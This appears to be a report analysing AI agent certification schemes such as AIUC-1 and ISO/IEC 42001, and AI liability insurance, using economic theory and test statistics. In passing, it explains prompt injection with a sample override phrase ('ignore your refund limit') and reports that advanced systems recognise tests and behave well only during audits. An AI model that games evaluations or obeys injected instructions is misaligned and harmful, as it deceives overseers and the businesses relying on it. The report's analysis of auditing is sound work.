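An 85% pass rate for unsafe agents is plausible because tests can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 50,000 conversations, and ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests resembled ordinary conversations, the tests would have about an 11% chance of triggering it, so about 89% of agents with the fault would pass. Testers who actively try to break an agent should catch more, but how many more depends on whether they think of the right attack.

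### Why certifiers may publish only a pass

A buyer would learn more from the detailed results than from a pass. But *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and buyers treat uncertified products as worthless. Buyers learn nothing from a certificate that every product can get, so they will pay the average of $50 for a certified product. The certifier can charge $49, and every vendor will pay, because they keep $1 instead of earning nothing. If the certificate stated each product's exact value, vendors of products worth less than $49 would refuse, and the certifier would lose nearly half its customers.

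Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition may affect more than disclosure when vendors choose who certifies them.

Pass-or-fail reporting is common in older certification schemes. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, typically keeps exact test results confidential. The paper also contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product meets a standard, with its mandatory EnergyGuide label for large appliances, which gives energy use and expected cost. A buyer can use EnergyGuide to compare two products that both qualify for Energy Star.

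A certificate can make products safer even if it separates vendors poorly. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose how good to make their product. In the model, a certifier gives sellers more reason to raise quality, although quality stays below the level they would choose if buyers had full information. If preparing for an AIUC-1 audit led every vendor to fix its agent, customers would be better off. A vendor could fairly claim credit for its repairs, but the certificate would no longer distinguish it from other vendors.

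### Warranties and the vendor's own money

Vendors can also convey quality without a certifier. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts with sellers who may be vague but cannot lie. If a box could hold up to 100 apples and the seller promises "at least six", a rational buyer will conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the label is blank, the buyer will conclude that the box is empty. By this reasoning, a buyer who sees a test count without a pass rate should assume the lowest pass rate that could still earn the certificate.

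Few buyers are likely to be this suspicious. Grossman's result also fails, as he warned, if disclosure costs the seller anything. A vendor may withhold a good pass rate just to avoid giving attackers or opposing lawyers a list of the tests its product failed.

When buyers cannot verify quality, a seller can promise to pay if the product fails. In Grossman's model, even a monopolist with a poor product offers a full warranty, because buyers would see anything less as an attempt to mislead them. Buyers don't learn the product's quality, but they don't need to because the seller compensates them in full. Grossman contrasted this with a model of Spence's, in which better firms reveal their quality by offering larger warranties.

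That second model meets the separating condition. Suppose a failure costs a customer $100,000 and happens to 1% of a safe agent's customers and 10% of an unsafe agent's. A full warranty then costs the safe vendor an average of $1,000 per customer and the unsafe vendor $10,000. If customers will pay $6,000 more for an agent with the warranty, only the safe vendor gains by offering it.

Suppose both vendors insure their warranties with a company that cannot tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the insurer breaks even (ignoring its expenses) by charging $5,500 per customer. Both vendors then gain by offering the warranty, so it no longer distinguishes them. Grossman recognised this problem and argued that the seller has to provide the cover, so that its terms vary with the seller, unless an insurer knows each seller's quality and prices accordingly. Grossman thought such insurers were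 rare. Grossman also observed that people can buy insurance against theft, but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm.

A vendor's own promise to pay for harm is weak evidence of safety if the vendor couldn't afford to keep it. An unsafe start-up loses little by promising more than it has, because it will go bankrupt before paying in full. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns that a large enough catastrophe would put even the leading AI developers in this position. Insurance makes payment more likely, but it also makes the promise a weaker sign of the product's quality. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, reverses some of this effect if it is a large enough expense for the vendor.

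### What a policy reveals about the company that bought it

Merely having insurance is weak evidence that a vendor is safe if almost any vendor can buy it. Suppose half of vendors are safe, and an insurer accepts 98% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones. An insured vendor then has a 51% chance of being safe. If the insurer instead refused 60% of the unsafe ones, being insured would be about as informative as the strict certificate above.

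Trout, who works at AIUC, argues that proof of insurance can help young AI vendors win over wary business customers. Part of the argument is that insurers look for "good risk" when choosing clients. Cyber insurers, for example, assess an applicant's security at length before accepting it. Insurers who assess AI agents this way will produce useful information, but customers rarely see it. A vendor refused by one insurer won't advertise the refusal and can apply to another.

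The premium could reveal more than the policy's existence. If an insurer quotes two similar vendors $10,000 and $60,000 for the same cover, it evidently thinks the second is riskier. But Trout acknowledges that insurers can price by company size, scale of deployment and economic sector while ignoring what the client does to prevent losses. A low premium might then mean only that the vendor is small. To learn much from a premium, a customer would have to compare vendors of similar size in the same sector whose policies have the same limit, deductible and exclusions.

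The amount of cover is harder still to interpret, because riskier firms may want more of it. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled customers who know their own chance of an accident and insurers who don't. Suppose a fault would cost a firm $1 million, and each year it affects 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones. If insurers charged each firm its expected loss, full cover would cost careful firms $20,000 and careless firms $100,000. But if an insurer offers full cover for $20,000, the careless firms buy it too and the insurer loses money.

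Charging everyone the average expected loss doesn't work either. With equal numbers of each type, that average is $60,000, three times the careful firms' expected loss. A competitor can attract the careful firms with a policy that offers $100,000 less cover and charges $6,000 less. Careful firms gain by switching because the cover they give up would have paid them an average of only $2,000 a year. Careless firms would lose an average of $10,000 a year in payouts, so they stay, and the original insurer loses money on them. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, the only arrangement that can last is a pair of policies. Careless firms buy full cover at the high rate, while careful firms buy partial cover at the low rate, with a deductible just large enough to deter the careless ones. If there are few careless firms, even this pair breaks down and the market has no stable outcome.

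Riskier parties tend to be the keenest buyers of insurance, a pattern called adverse selection. A vendor that advertises a high limit and no deductible may therefore have bought that coverage because it expects to make claims. A generous warranty that the vendor funds itself suggests a safer product, because the vendor will pay for the failures. This reasoning about insurance assumes that insurers cannot judge their customers' risk, so it applies less well to an insurer that tests the AI agent before quoting.

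Careful firms may also buy more insurance than careless ones. Hemenway (1992), in *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, argued that some people dislike risk so much that they take precautions and buy cover, while risk-seekers tend to do neither. In survey data, drivers with liability insurance were less likely than others to drink and drive. De Donder and Hindriks, in *Does Propitious Selection Explain Why Riskier People Buy Less Insurance?*, describe tests of insurance markets in which riskier people had bought less cover, the opposite of the standard prediction.

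*Sources of Advantageous Selection* points out that any private information, not just temperament, could produce this pattern if it is associated with both more coverage and lower risk. For instance, an AI vendor with an experienced legal team might both buy more insurance and restrict what its agent can do.

But *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) describes a market in which careful customers keep premiums low, and the low premiums draw in reckless customers who would otherwise have gone without insurance. Similarly, if customers start to require insurance from every AI vendor, reckless vendors could buy it to make sales, whatever they thought of the risk. So a vendor that bought substantial cover before anyone asked for it may deserve a little more credit than one that bought the minimum to satisfy a questionnaire. The evidence for both theories comes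 mostly from individuals rather than companies, so it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

### The case for certification in "Closing the AI Trust Gap"

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council published in July, makes the case for certification by applying Akerlof's argument to AI. Companies that spend heavily on safety teams and testing cannot prove that their products are better, so buyers discount everyone's claims and the spending earns little return. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

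Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't expect voluntary disclosure to solve this. A company that documents its system's flaws exposes them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, a risk that silent companies avoid. This is a good reply to Grossman's example of the apple seller, who takes no such risk by disclosing. It also strengthens the case for an outside examiner who can see the flaws and publish a judgement without publishing every detail.

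The paper sets five requirements for a certification scheme. The scheme should produce comparable results, evaluate deployed systems as well as models, measure benefits alongside risks, be independent of the AI industry, and give the market a usable signal. The paper reviews ten existing instruments and finds that none combines all the desired components. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but gives it no credit as a market signal, although Intercom already uses its certificate as one.

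Several of these requirements would help satisfy the separating condition. An independent certifier that examines real deployments is harder to fool than one that reads policies, which raises c_U. A vendor whose agent keeps failing should also find it harder to produce evidence collected over time. The proposed tiers, modelled on the four levels of the green-building scheme LEED, would give buyers more information than the single pass grade in Lizzeri's model.

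Other parts of the plan could make a certificate less informative about safety. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible organisations already generate. That keeps the cost low for careful vendors, but careless ones can write policies and run tests too. LEED lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If an AI scheme did the same, a very useful agent with a dangerous fault could earn a high tier, and a buyer interested in safety would need to check the separate safety score.

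The argument is weakest on demand. The proposal is to include the certificate in procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing, because buyers may otherwise ignore it. The precedent cited is SOC 2, which became practically mandatory once business customers required it. But SOC 2's spread shows only that the benefit of being certified (b) can become very large. It doesn't show that the cost of certification to an unsafe vendor (c_U) stayed above that benefit. Stronger demand makes a strict scheme more influential, but it also gives every vendor that can barely pass a lenient one a reason to do so.

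Audits may become easier for unsafe AI systems to pass. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An unsafe agent that behaves well only during the audit moves the scheme from the table's 40% column towards its 85% column. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also recommend monitoring after deployment, which would catch some of these agents, provided that the certifier can withdraw the certificate quickly.

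They also acknowledge that industry can capture certifiers, and propose regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent decisions. Consistency is not enough, because two certifiers can be equally lenient. A more direct check would be to send certifiers a mix of sound agents and agents with planted faults, without revealing which are which, and publish the share of faulty agents that pass. Buyers need at least a rough idea of that share, which corresponds to the 40% or 85% in the earlier example, to work out how much a certificate is worth.

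## What does an AI certificate test?

An audit can catch only the kinds of fault it checks for, so the share of unsafe agents that pass depends on what the examiner checks. AIUC supplied the 15 July 2026 version of the AIUC-1 requirements along with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board. The standard has 51 active requirements in six domains, though the numbering reaches 53 because AIUC merged two requirements into others earlier in the year. Each requirement has a list of controls, which are the practical measures a vendor takes to meet it.

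| Domain | Active requirements | Those that call for outside testing | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | 1 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as deception |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Restrict unsafe actions through other software |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Write a plan for security breaches |
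| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

Only six requirements call for an outside party to test how the agent behaves. These tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's job, hallucinations (false statements an AI system presents as fact), tool calls (actions the agent takes through other software), and any further risks on the vendor's own list, called a risk taxonomy. The taxonomy also guides the scope of several of the other tests, so testers may miss a danger that the vendor overlooked. Limebear includes data leakage among the faults AIUC probes for, so the testing may go beyond these six requirements in practice.

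Much of the standard is optional. Limebear counts 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory. AIUC's submission treats at least five whole requirements as optional, and three of those concern supervision of the running agent: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across risk categories, and letting users pause or stop the agent. Human approval of sensitive actions is also an optional control. A certified refund agent should therefore have transaction limits, which are a core control, but it can pay out within those limits without human approval. That may be sensible for a $20 refund, but it means certification does not guarantee human supervision.

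Two certified vendors may also have met different controls. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer controls than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive data.

### Requirements that documents can satisfy

Seven requirements, all in the accountability domain, begin with the word "document". The vendor writes down its plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations, who approves changes, how it stores data, where it processes data and which laws apply. An auditor can check that a plan exists and names a responsible person, but can't tell from reading it whether staff could stop a misbehaving agent at night.

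Some requirements whose titles suggest a technical barrier can also be met with documents alone. The only core control under "Prevent IP violations" is to document the protections that the model's developer offers, such as an indemnity clause. Screening outputs for copyrighted material is optional. Under "Protect IP & trade secrets", the only core control is guidance for users on protecting confidential information, while software that detects such information in the agent's outputs is optional.

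AIUC-1's two society requirements concern the gravest harms, which are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A vendor can "implement or document" guardrails against them, and the core evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer. Monitoring the agent itself for misuse is optional. This division of labour is reasonable because a firm that sells customer-service software can't test a model's knowledge of pathogens as well as the developer can. But AIUC-1 adds little independent evidence about these harms.

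The July 2026 text contains two requirements missing from CompliancePoint's list, which describes an earlier version with 49. Both matter mostly for coding agents. One requires safeguards against leaking credentials, such as scanning users' prompts for access keys and keeping those keys out of the code the agent writes. The other requires safeguards that "promote secure patterns" in generated code. For example, the agent might use an established login library instead of inventing one, and check that a software package exists before including it. Lovable announced its certificate a week after the release and cited 51 requirements, so its audit probably included both. But neither requires an outside tester to attack the finished apps.

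### From scoping to certificate

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the first step, scoping, in which the vendor and auditor define which agent the certificate will cover, review its architecture and agree on the evidence the auditor needs. According to CompliancePoint, the vendor also completes a questionnaire with its auditor because the agent's capabilities and architecture affect which controls apply.

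The vendor then gathers its evidence and fixes whatever is missing. Schellman says AIUC's own team helps by looking for gaps and working with the vendor to close them, for instance by updating policies, whereas Sensiba says that it collects and reviews the evidence. If Schellman is right, AIUC helps prepare agents that it later tests, which is a potential conflict of interest.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent. Limebear says AIUC does this on the vendor's production system, the one customers use, with simulations modelled on real incidents. The testers look for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and openings for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For instance, a customer might attach a receipt that includes the words "ignore your refund limit". Sensiba says that before vendors receive the certificate, they fix the vulnerabilities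 that the testers find.

The published requirements don't set a pass mark for these tests. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of one requirement, lists the testing as mandatory every three months. The typical evidence is a report with the testing method, findings and a timetable for fixes. Under this wording, a vendor whose agent hallucinated in 8% of tests could meet the requirement if it tracked its fixes. AIUC may well apply a stricter threshold when it decides on a certificate, but buyers can't find that threshold in the text. The only performance figure in the standard is a 10% rise or fall in test scores, given as an example of a change that needs the vendor's internal approval.

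After the tests, an outside auditor weighs all the evidence. Sensiba says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, not just policies. Besides Sensiba and BSI, auditors include Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind.

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC and Sensiba, who are better placed to know, say that AIUC issues it after receiving the auditor's report. The two accounts may describe different decisions, with the auditor judging whether the agent conforms and AIUC acting on that judgement. It isn't clear whether AIUC can overrule an auditor.

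Accounts of who approves the auditors can also mislead. When Schellman announced that it would audit against AIUC-1, its chief executive called it the first "authorized" auditor of the standard and, in the same sentence, the first ANAB-accredited certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. The ANAB accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001 only, though a quick reader might think ANAB oversees both. AIUC approves its own auditors, so calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority, as Zeltser points out.

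The full audit takes place once a year, and the certificate stays valid for its 12 months only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. Zeltser recommends asking vendors for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC can also update the standard each quarter, so two current certificates may be based on different versions of it. If one coding agent passed its audit in February 2026 and another in August, probably only the second audit included the requirement on generated code.

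### What falls outside the certificate

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and deployment setting to include. Schellman says companies with several agents typically certify the riskiest one first. That would be the most useful to buyers, but none of the 51 requirements obliges vendors to do it.

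Vendors have used this freedom broadly. Recraft (2025) announced that it was the first image-generation company to earn the certificate. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an agent is software that pursues a goal and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. A program that only turns a description into a picture would hardly meet that definition, though Recraft may have certified something that does more.

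The product can also change after the audit. Suppose AIUC tests the refund agent on 1 March and the vendor switches to a new model on 10 March. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to test significant changes internally and have a named person approve them, but outside testers may not see the new version until the end of May. If the vendor changes its model every month, outside testers will test about one version in three.

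A customer's choices can also take an agent outside the tested setup. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a list of changes that should prompt a targeted reassessment, including new tools, different transaction limits and new countries or groups of customers. A retailer would make three of these changes if it raised the refund limit from $50 to $500, connected a second payment system and opened the agent to shoppers abroad.

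Buyers need to know which of these risks they must manage. AIUC-1 has an optional control for this, a document that divides security responsibilities between the platform provider and the company that deploys the agent.

### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs advertises 5,835 tests of its voice agents, which Limebear says covered 14 categories of risk. Suppose, generously, that the agents passed every one. If each test had the same chance p of failing, and the tests were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^5,835. This falls to 5% when

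p ≈ 3 / 5,835 ≈ 0.05%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.05%, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20, so 0.05% is called the 95% upper bound. That rate equals about 500 failures per million conversations. The true rate could be far lower, but the test count alone isn't enough to establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in 50,000 conversations, ElevenLabs would need about 150,000 tests without a failure.

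A buyer who cares about one kind of failure has less evidence. If ElevenLabs spread the tests evenly, each category received about 417, and no failures in 417 tests gives an upper bound of 0.7%, or about 7,000 failures per million. Five failures among all 5,835 tests would raise the overall bound to 0.18%, more than three times what it would be with no failures.

The calculation is valid only if the tests were independent, and they may not have been. Testers can produce many variants of one attack by changing its wording. If the 5,835 tests were variants of 200 basic scenarios, and the agent responded the same way to every variant of a scenario, there would in effect be only 200 tests, and the upper bound would be 1.5%.

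The tests would also have to resemble real use, which adversarial tests aren't designed to do. Most customers don't try to trick an agent, so it may fail less often in ordinary conversations than under attack. But a determined attacker can keep trying. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that attack success rates rose from 57% to 80% with 25 attempts, and concludes that single-run security assessments give false assurance. These numbers also illustrate the problem with assuming independence. If each attempt had a separate 57% chance of success, the success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%, not 80%. Evidently some attacks work on a later try and others hardly ever work.

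Repairs also make the count harder to interpret. If the vendor fixed the failures AIUC found and AIUC then reran the same tests, a perfect score would show that those faults were gone, but it would be weaker evidence about attacks nobody had tried yet.

The tests are still useful because thousands of attacks will probably expose common faults that a buyer's own trial would miss, and the vendor can then fix them. But a buyer can't judge how safe the agent is from the number of attacks alone. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if companies report them selectively or unclearly, and propose a standard way to report the context behind the results. AIUC made a similar recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, listing test conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results among the evidence that a bank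 might want for a high-risk system. Besides the missing failure count, it would help to know how many distinct scenarios ElevenLabs' figure covers, how often the testers repeated each one and whether the total includes retests after repairs.

### Certificates for management and security controls

For an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a company first defines which policies, roles and procedures make up the AI management system to be audited, according to Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*. The auditors evaluate how the company assesses and treats risks, check its selection of controls, and review the management system's design and documentation, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for its clients.

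Suppose a vendor's refund agent pays the wrong customer once in every 200 refunds. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the vendor had identified the risk, made someone responsible for it and decided what to do. If the vendor reduced the error rate to one in 1,000 and formally accepted the remaining risk, it could probably conform. A vendor that had never assessed the risk might fail the audit even if its agent had never made a mistake. The standard sets no maximum error rate. Sensiba, which audits against it, says the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how severely the agent fails when they don't.

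ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have more outside supervision than AIUC-1's auditors. A separate standard for certifiers sets requirements for their competence and handling of conflicts of interest, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, shows that the certifier must also keep the authority to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. Limebear describes a three-year certification cycle with annual surveillance audits. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that someone competent has checked the company's procedures.

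SOC 2 is even further from the agent's behaviour. An examiner might look at which employees can log in to the database the refund agent uses, but wouldn't test whether a customer can talk the agent into revealing what the database contains. Limebear describes the scope as infrastructure and processes. The report covers these only as they were on a single date or over a past period.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is still useful alongside AIUC-1. If a vendor changes its model nine days after a test, buyers depend on the vendor's own procedures for approving changes until the next test. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check how well the company runs procedures of that kind. Zeltser advises buyers to check for that certificate too, because either one alone gives an incomplete picture of a vendor's governance.

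### How much the auditor could see

Two auditors can apply the same requirements but have very different access to the vendor's systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that would let readers know which kind of audit took place. The levels rise from "limited" to "very high" as auditors gain more access and make more comprehensive assessments, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about Averi, the auditing institute that Brundage founded.

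How much an audit of the refund agent can establish depends on the auditor's access to its logs. An auditor who receives 100 records chosen by the vendor can confirm only that those records are in order. An auditor who can search every record can look for any refund above the limit, but may still miss a payment if the vendor can edit the logs and someone has deleted the entry. Ruling that out would take copies that the vendor cannot alter. A clean result is stronger evidence in each successive case, although the certificate might look the same.

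AIUC-1's core controls include logging tool calls, and Sensiba says auditors review the logs. But tamper-evident logs, which would reveal that someone had deleted or changed a record, are optional. So are complete records of tasks that an agent carries out in several steps or hands to other agents. Yet AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to rely on records of what an agent did, because a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps it took. If supervisors follow that advice, they may want to treat these optional controls as essential.

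An AIUC-1 audit doesn't come with an assurance level. If it did, the level would probably be towards the lower end, since the vendor chooses the scope and supplies much of the evidence. AIUC's certificates could state whether the auditor searched the logs directly or worked from a selection the vendor provided.

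## How much loss does the insurance behind the claim cover?

A buyer who wants to know what a certificate covers can ask the vendor for the audit report. The equivalent document for insurance is the policy itself, and few buyers will see it. Six questions decide whether the cover is substantial or thin:

1. Who is insured? It may be the vendor, the retailer that uses the agent, or both.
2. What triggers payment? A policy might pay after a lawsuit, after a written demand, or when the agent's measured performance falls below a target.
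3. What is the limit for each claim, and for all claims together?
4. Do legal costs use up the limit? If so, a $5 million policy has only $3 million left for victims after $2 million in lawyers' fees.
5. What does the policy exclude?
6. What can void the cover? Common causes are a false answer on the application and late notice of a claim. An AI policy might also require the vendor to keep a particular safeguard switched on.

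A vendor can sometimes add the retailer to its policy as an "additional insured", which lets the retailer claim under it. Honigman, a law firm, warns that this status protects a customer only if the underlying policy covers the loss. It also says a certificate of insurance, the short summary that vendors usually send, is not enough. The customer has to confirm that the policy covers AI claims and does not exclude hallucinations, bias or intellectual property infringement.

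A policy for technology companies may also exclude liability that the vendor took on by contract. Armilla therefore suggests that vendors ask their brokers whether such an exclusion leaves their indemnities and guarantees to customers uninsured. If it does, the vendor's insurance would not cover a promise to reimburse the retailer for wrongful refunds.

### What five insurers offer

Public accounts of AI insurance give partial answers to the first three questions and almost no answers to the other three. One of the fuller accounts is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The table combines it with announcements from Armilla (2026) and from Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo. "Not stated" means that these accounts omit the term, though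 the insurer may still disclose it to brokers and applicants.

| Product | Who can be insured | What triggers payment | Highest stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with certified agents, such as ElevenLabs | Harm caused by an agent, with no exact trigger stated | $50 million per insured |
| Armilla | Companies that build AI or embed it in their operations | Claims by others over hallucinations, an agent's wrong decisions or leaked data, among other things | $25 million in total per company |
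| Munich Re's aiSure | A company that agrees a performance target with the insurer | Measured performance below the target | Not stated |
| Testudo | Mid-sized and large companies that use generative AI | Legal claims by others over what the AI produced | $9.25 million per insured |
| AXA XL's endorsement to its cyber policy | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, or violations of the EU AI Act | Not stated |

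These are the highest limits on offer, and a particular vendor may have bought much less. Armilla's $25 million is a limit for all claims together, but it is unclear whether AIUC's $50 million is too or applies to each claim. Atrium says that Testudo's policy pays legal costs as well as damages, but not whether the legal costs come out of the $9.25 million. None of the accounts gives a full list of exclusions or the conditions that would void the cover. A retailer that has read only the announcements therefore can't tell how likely any of the five is to pay for a given failure.

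The triggers differ enough that one policy could cover a failure that another does not. Suppose a vendor and Munich Re agree that a refund agent will handle at least 97% of requests correctly. If its accuracy falls to 94%, aiSure pays. If its accuracy stays at 98% but one of its mistakes sends $2 million to a fraudster, a policy with only that trigger pays nothing. A performance target suits frequent small errors, which are easy to measure, but is a poor fit for rare, expensive ones.

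Armilla's first policy had a similar restriction. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes how it would have applied to Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a nonexistent discount. According to Armilla, the policy would have paid if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations, so it might not have covered an error by a chatbot that was usually right. The policy Armilla announced in January 2026 lists hallucinations and inaccuracies alongside "measurable underperformance", so it may cover a single wrong answer, but confirming this would require the policy wording.

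Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it covers claims made while the policy is in force. If an agent leaks data in March, the insured company lets its policy lapse in June and the victims sue in September, the policy normally won't pay. A retailer would need to know that its vendor still has cover when the claim arrives, which could be years after it checked the vendor's paperwork.

Of the five, AXA XL's endorsement, an amendment that adds AI cover to a standard cyber policy, protects the narrowest range of companies. It does not cover those that only use another firm's AI service, such as ChatGPT, even though they are the customers most likely to need it. A retailer that bought the endorsement and then licensed a refund agent would probably not be covered for the agent's mistakes. CSIS explains that an insurer can inspect the training data and testing of a model that its client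 controls, but not of one that the client rents.

### Are customers of a certified agent insured?

Stan's statement that customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's doesn't fit how AIUC describes its business. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a podcast transcript from the law firm Orrick, Kvist described the certificate and the insurance as two separate things AIUC offers. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from the AI security company Mindgard, likewise describes the insurance as something companies may buy after certification. Fin's list of what a certified company receives doesn't include an insurance policy. A vendor can therefore have a certified agent and no AI insurance.

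If the vendor does buy a policy, it is unclear whether the policy also insures the vendor's customers, because reports of AIUC's launch disagree. Fortune reports that it does, and gives exposed personal data and misquoted tax information as examples of what a policy could cover. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says ElevenLabs' policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

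A policy can cover an agent's actions without covering the company that uses the agent. Suppose a retailer's ElevenLabs voice agent gives a shopper false information, and the shopper sues the retailer. A policy that insures only ElevenLabs would not pay for the retailer's defence, but one that covers the retailer could.

The ElevenLabs announcement is ambiguous about whether the company's customers are insured. A co-founder says the certification gives the company's partners the "AI insurance coverage they need". Since customers have to certify their own agents, this probably means they can apply for cover after doing so. A retailer should assume it is not insured until it has seen a policy that names it.

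### One fault and 1,000 customers

Software vendors sell the same product to many customers, so one fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose a fault in an AI model costs each of a vendor's 1,000 customers $200,000, and the vendor is liable for all of it. If the vendor's policy has a total limit of $50 million, it covers at most a quarter of the $200 million loss.

Total loss = 1,000 × $200,000 = $200 million

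Share covered = $50 million / $200 million = 25%

The policy pays 25 cents for each dollar of loss. If the customers share the money equally, each receives $50,000 and has to recover the remaining $150,000 from the vendor, which may be bankrupt by then. If the insurer instead pays claims in full as they are settled, the first 250 customers use up the policy limit, and the other 750, probably including small customers without lawyers, recover nothing.

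Legal costs could reduce the payment further if they count towards the limit. If they came to $10 million, the customers would get 20 cents per dollar of loss. Without legal costs, they would get 12.5 cents under Armilla's highest limit and less than 5 cents under Testudo's.

If the same fault affects only 20 customers and each loses $200,000, the total is $4 million, which is within all three limits. So a buyer needs to compare the limit with the number of customers the same fault could affect, not just with its own possible loss. Vendors rarely publish the two numbers together. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, but its announcement doesn't include a limit.

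The 25 cents also depends on the policy covering faults in the underlying model. Most agents run on another company's model, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to exclude losses from failures of these model providers, because such losses are currently uninsurable. If the vendor's policy followed this advice and the fault lay in the provider's model, the policy would pay the 1,000 customers nothing. Trout's many co-authors include two of AIUC's founders, although according to the report not every author endorses every claim. It is unclear whether AIUC's own policies contain this exclusion, so whether they do is one of the most useful questions a buyer could ask.

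Insurers normally rely on their clients having accidents at different times, so that premiums from all of them can pay for the losses of a few. But according to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If 100 vendors using the same model each had a $50 million policy, one fault in that model could cost their insurers $5 billion at once.

The vendor could also try to recover its losses from the model provider, but would probably recover little. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. A vendor that had spent $3 million on OpenAI's models in that time could recover at most 1.5% of the $200 million. OpenAI and other large providers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

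### Large losses and large limits

Losses from AI products so far range from trivial sums to more than any insurer will cover. CSIS lists several cases. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false promise. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI-generated search summaries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A $50 million policy would cover all of Air Canada's payment, less than half of what Wolf River seeks, and about 3% of Anthropic's settlement.

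These comparisons show only the scale of the limits. AIUC's policies cover the failures of agents, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, so such a policy might have paid none of it. CSIS also lists the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who impersonated its executives with deepfakes. Liability insurance for an AI vendor would be unlikely to cover that loss, because it came from a fraud by people using AI.

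Even the largest AI developers can't buy enough insurance to match their largest claims. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That would pay at most a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's, which Anthropic is paying from its own funds, according to CSIS. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. By contrast, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or cargo.

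Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, standards and models of large losses. If they are right, today's limits reflect an early stage of the market, but those limits still apply to an agent that a retailer buys this year.

### Why ordinary policies are adding AI exclusions

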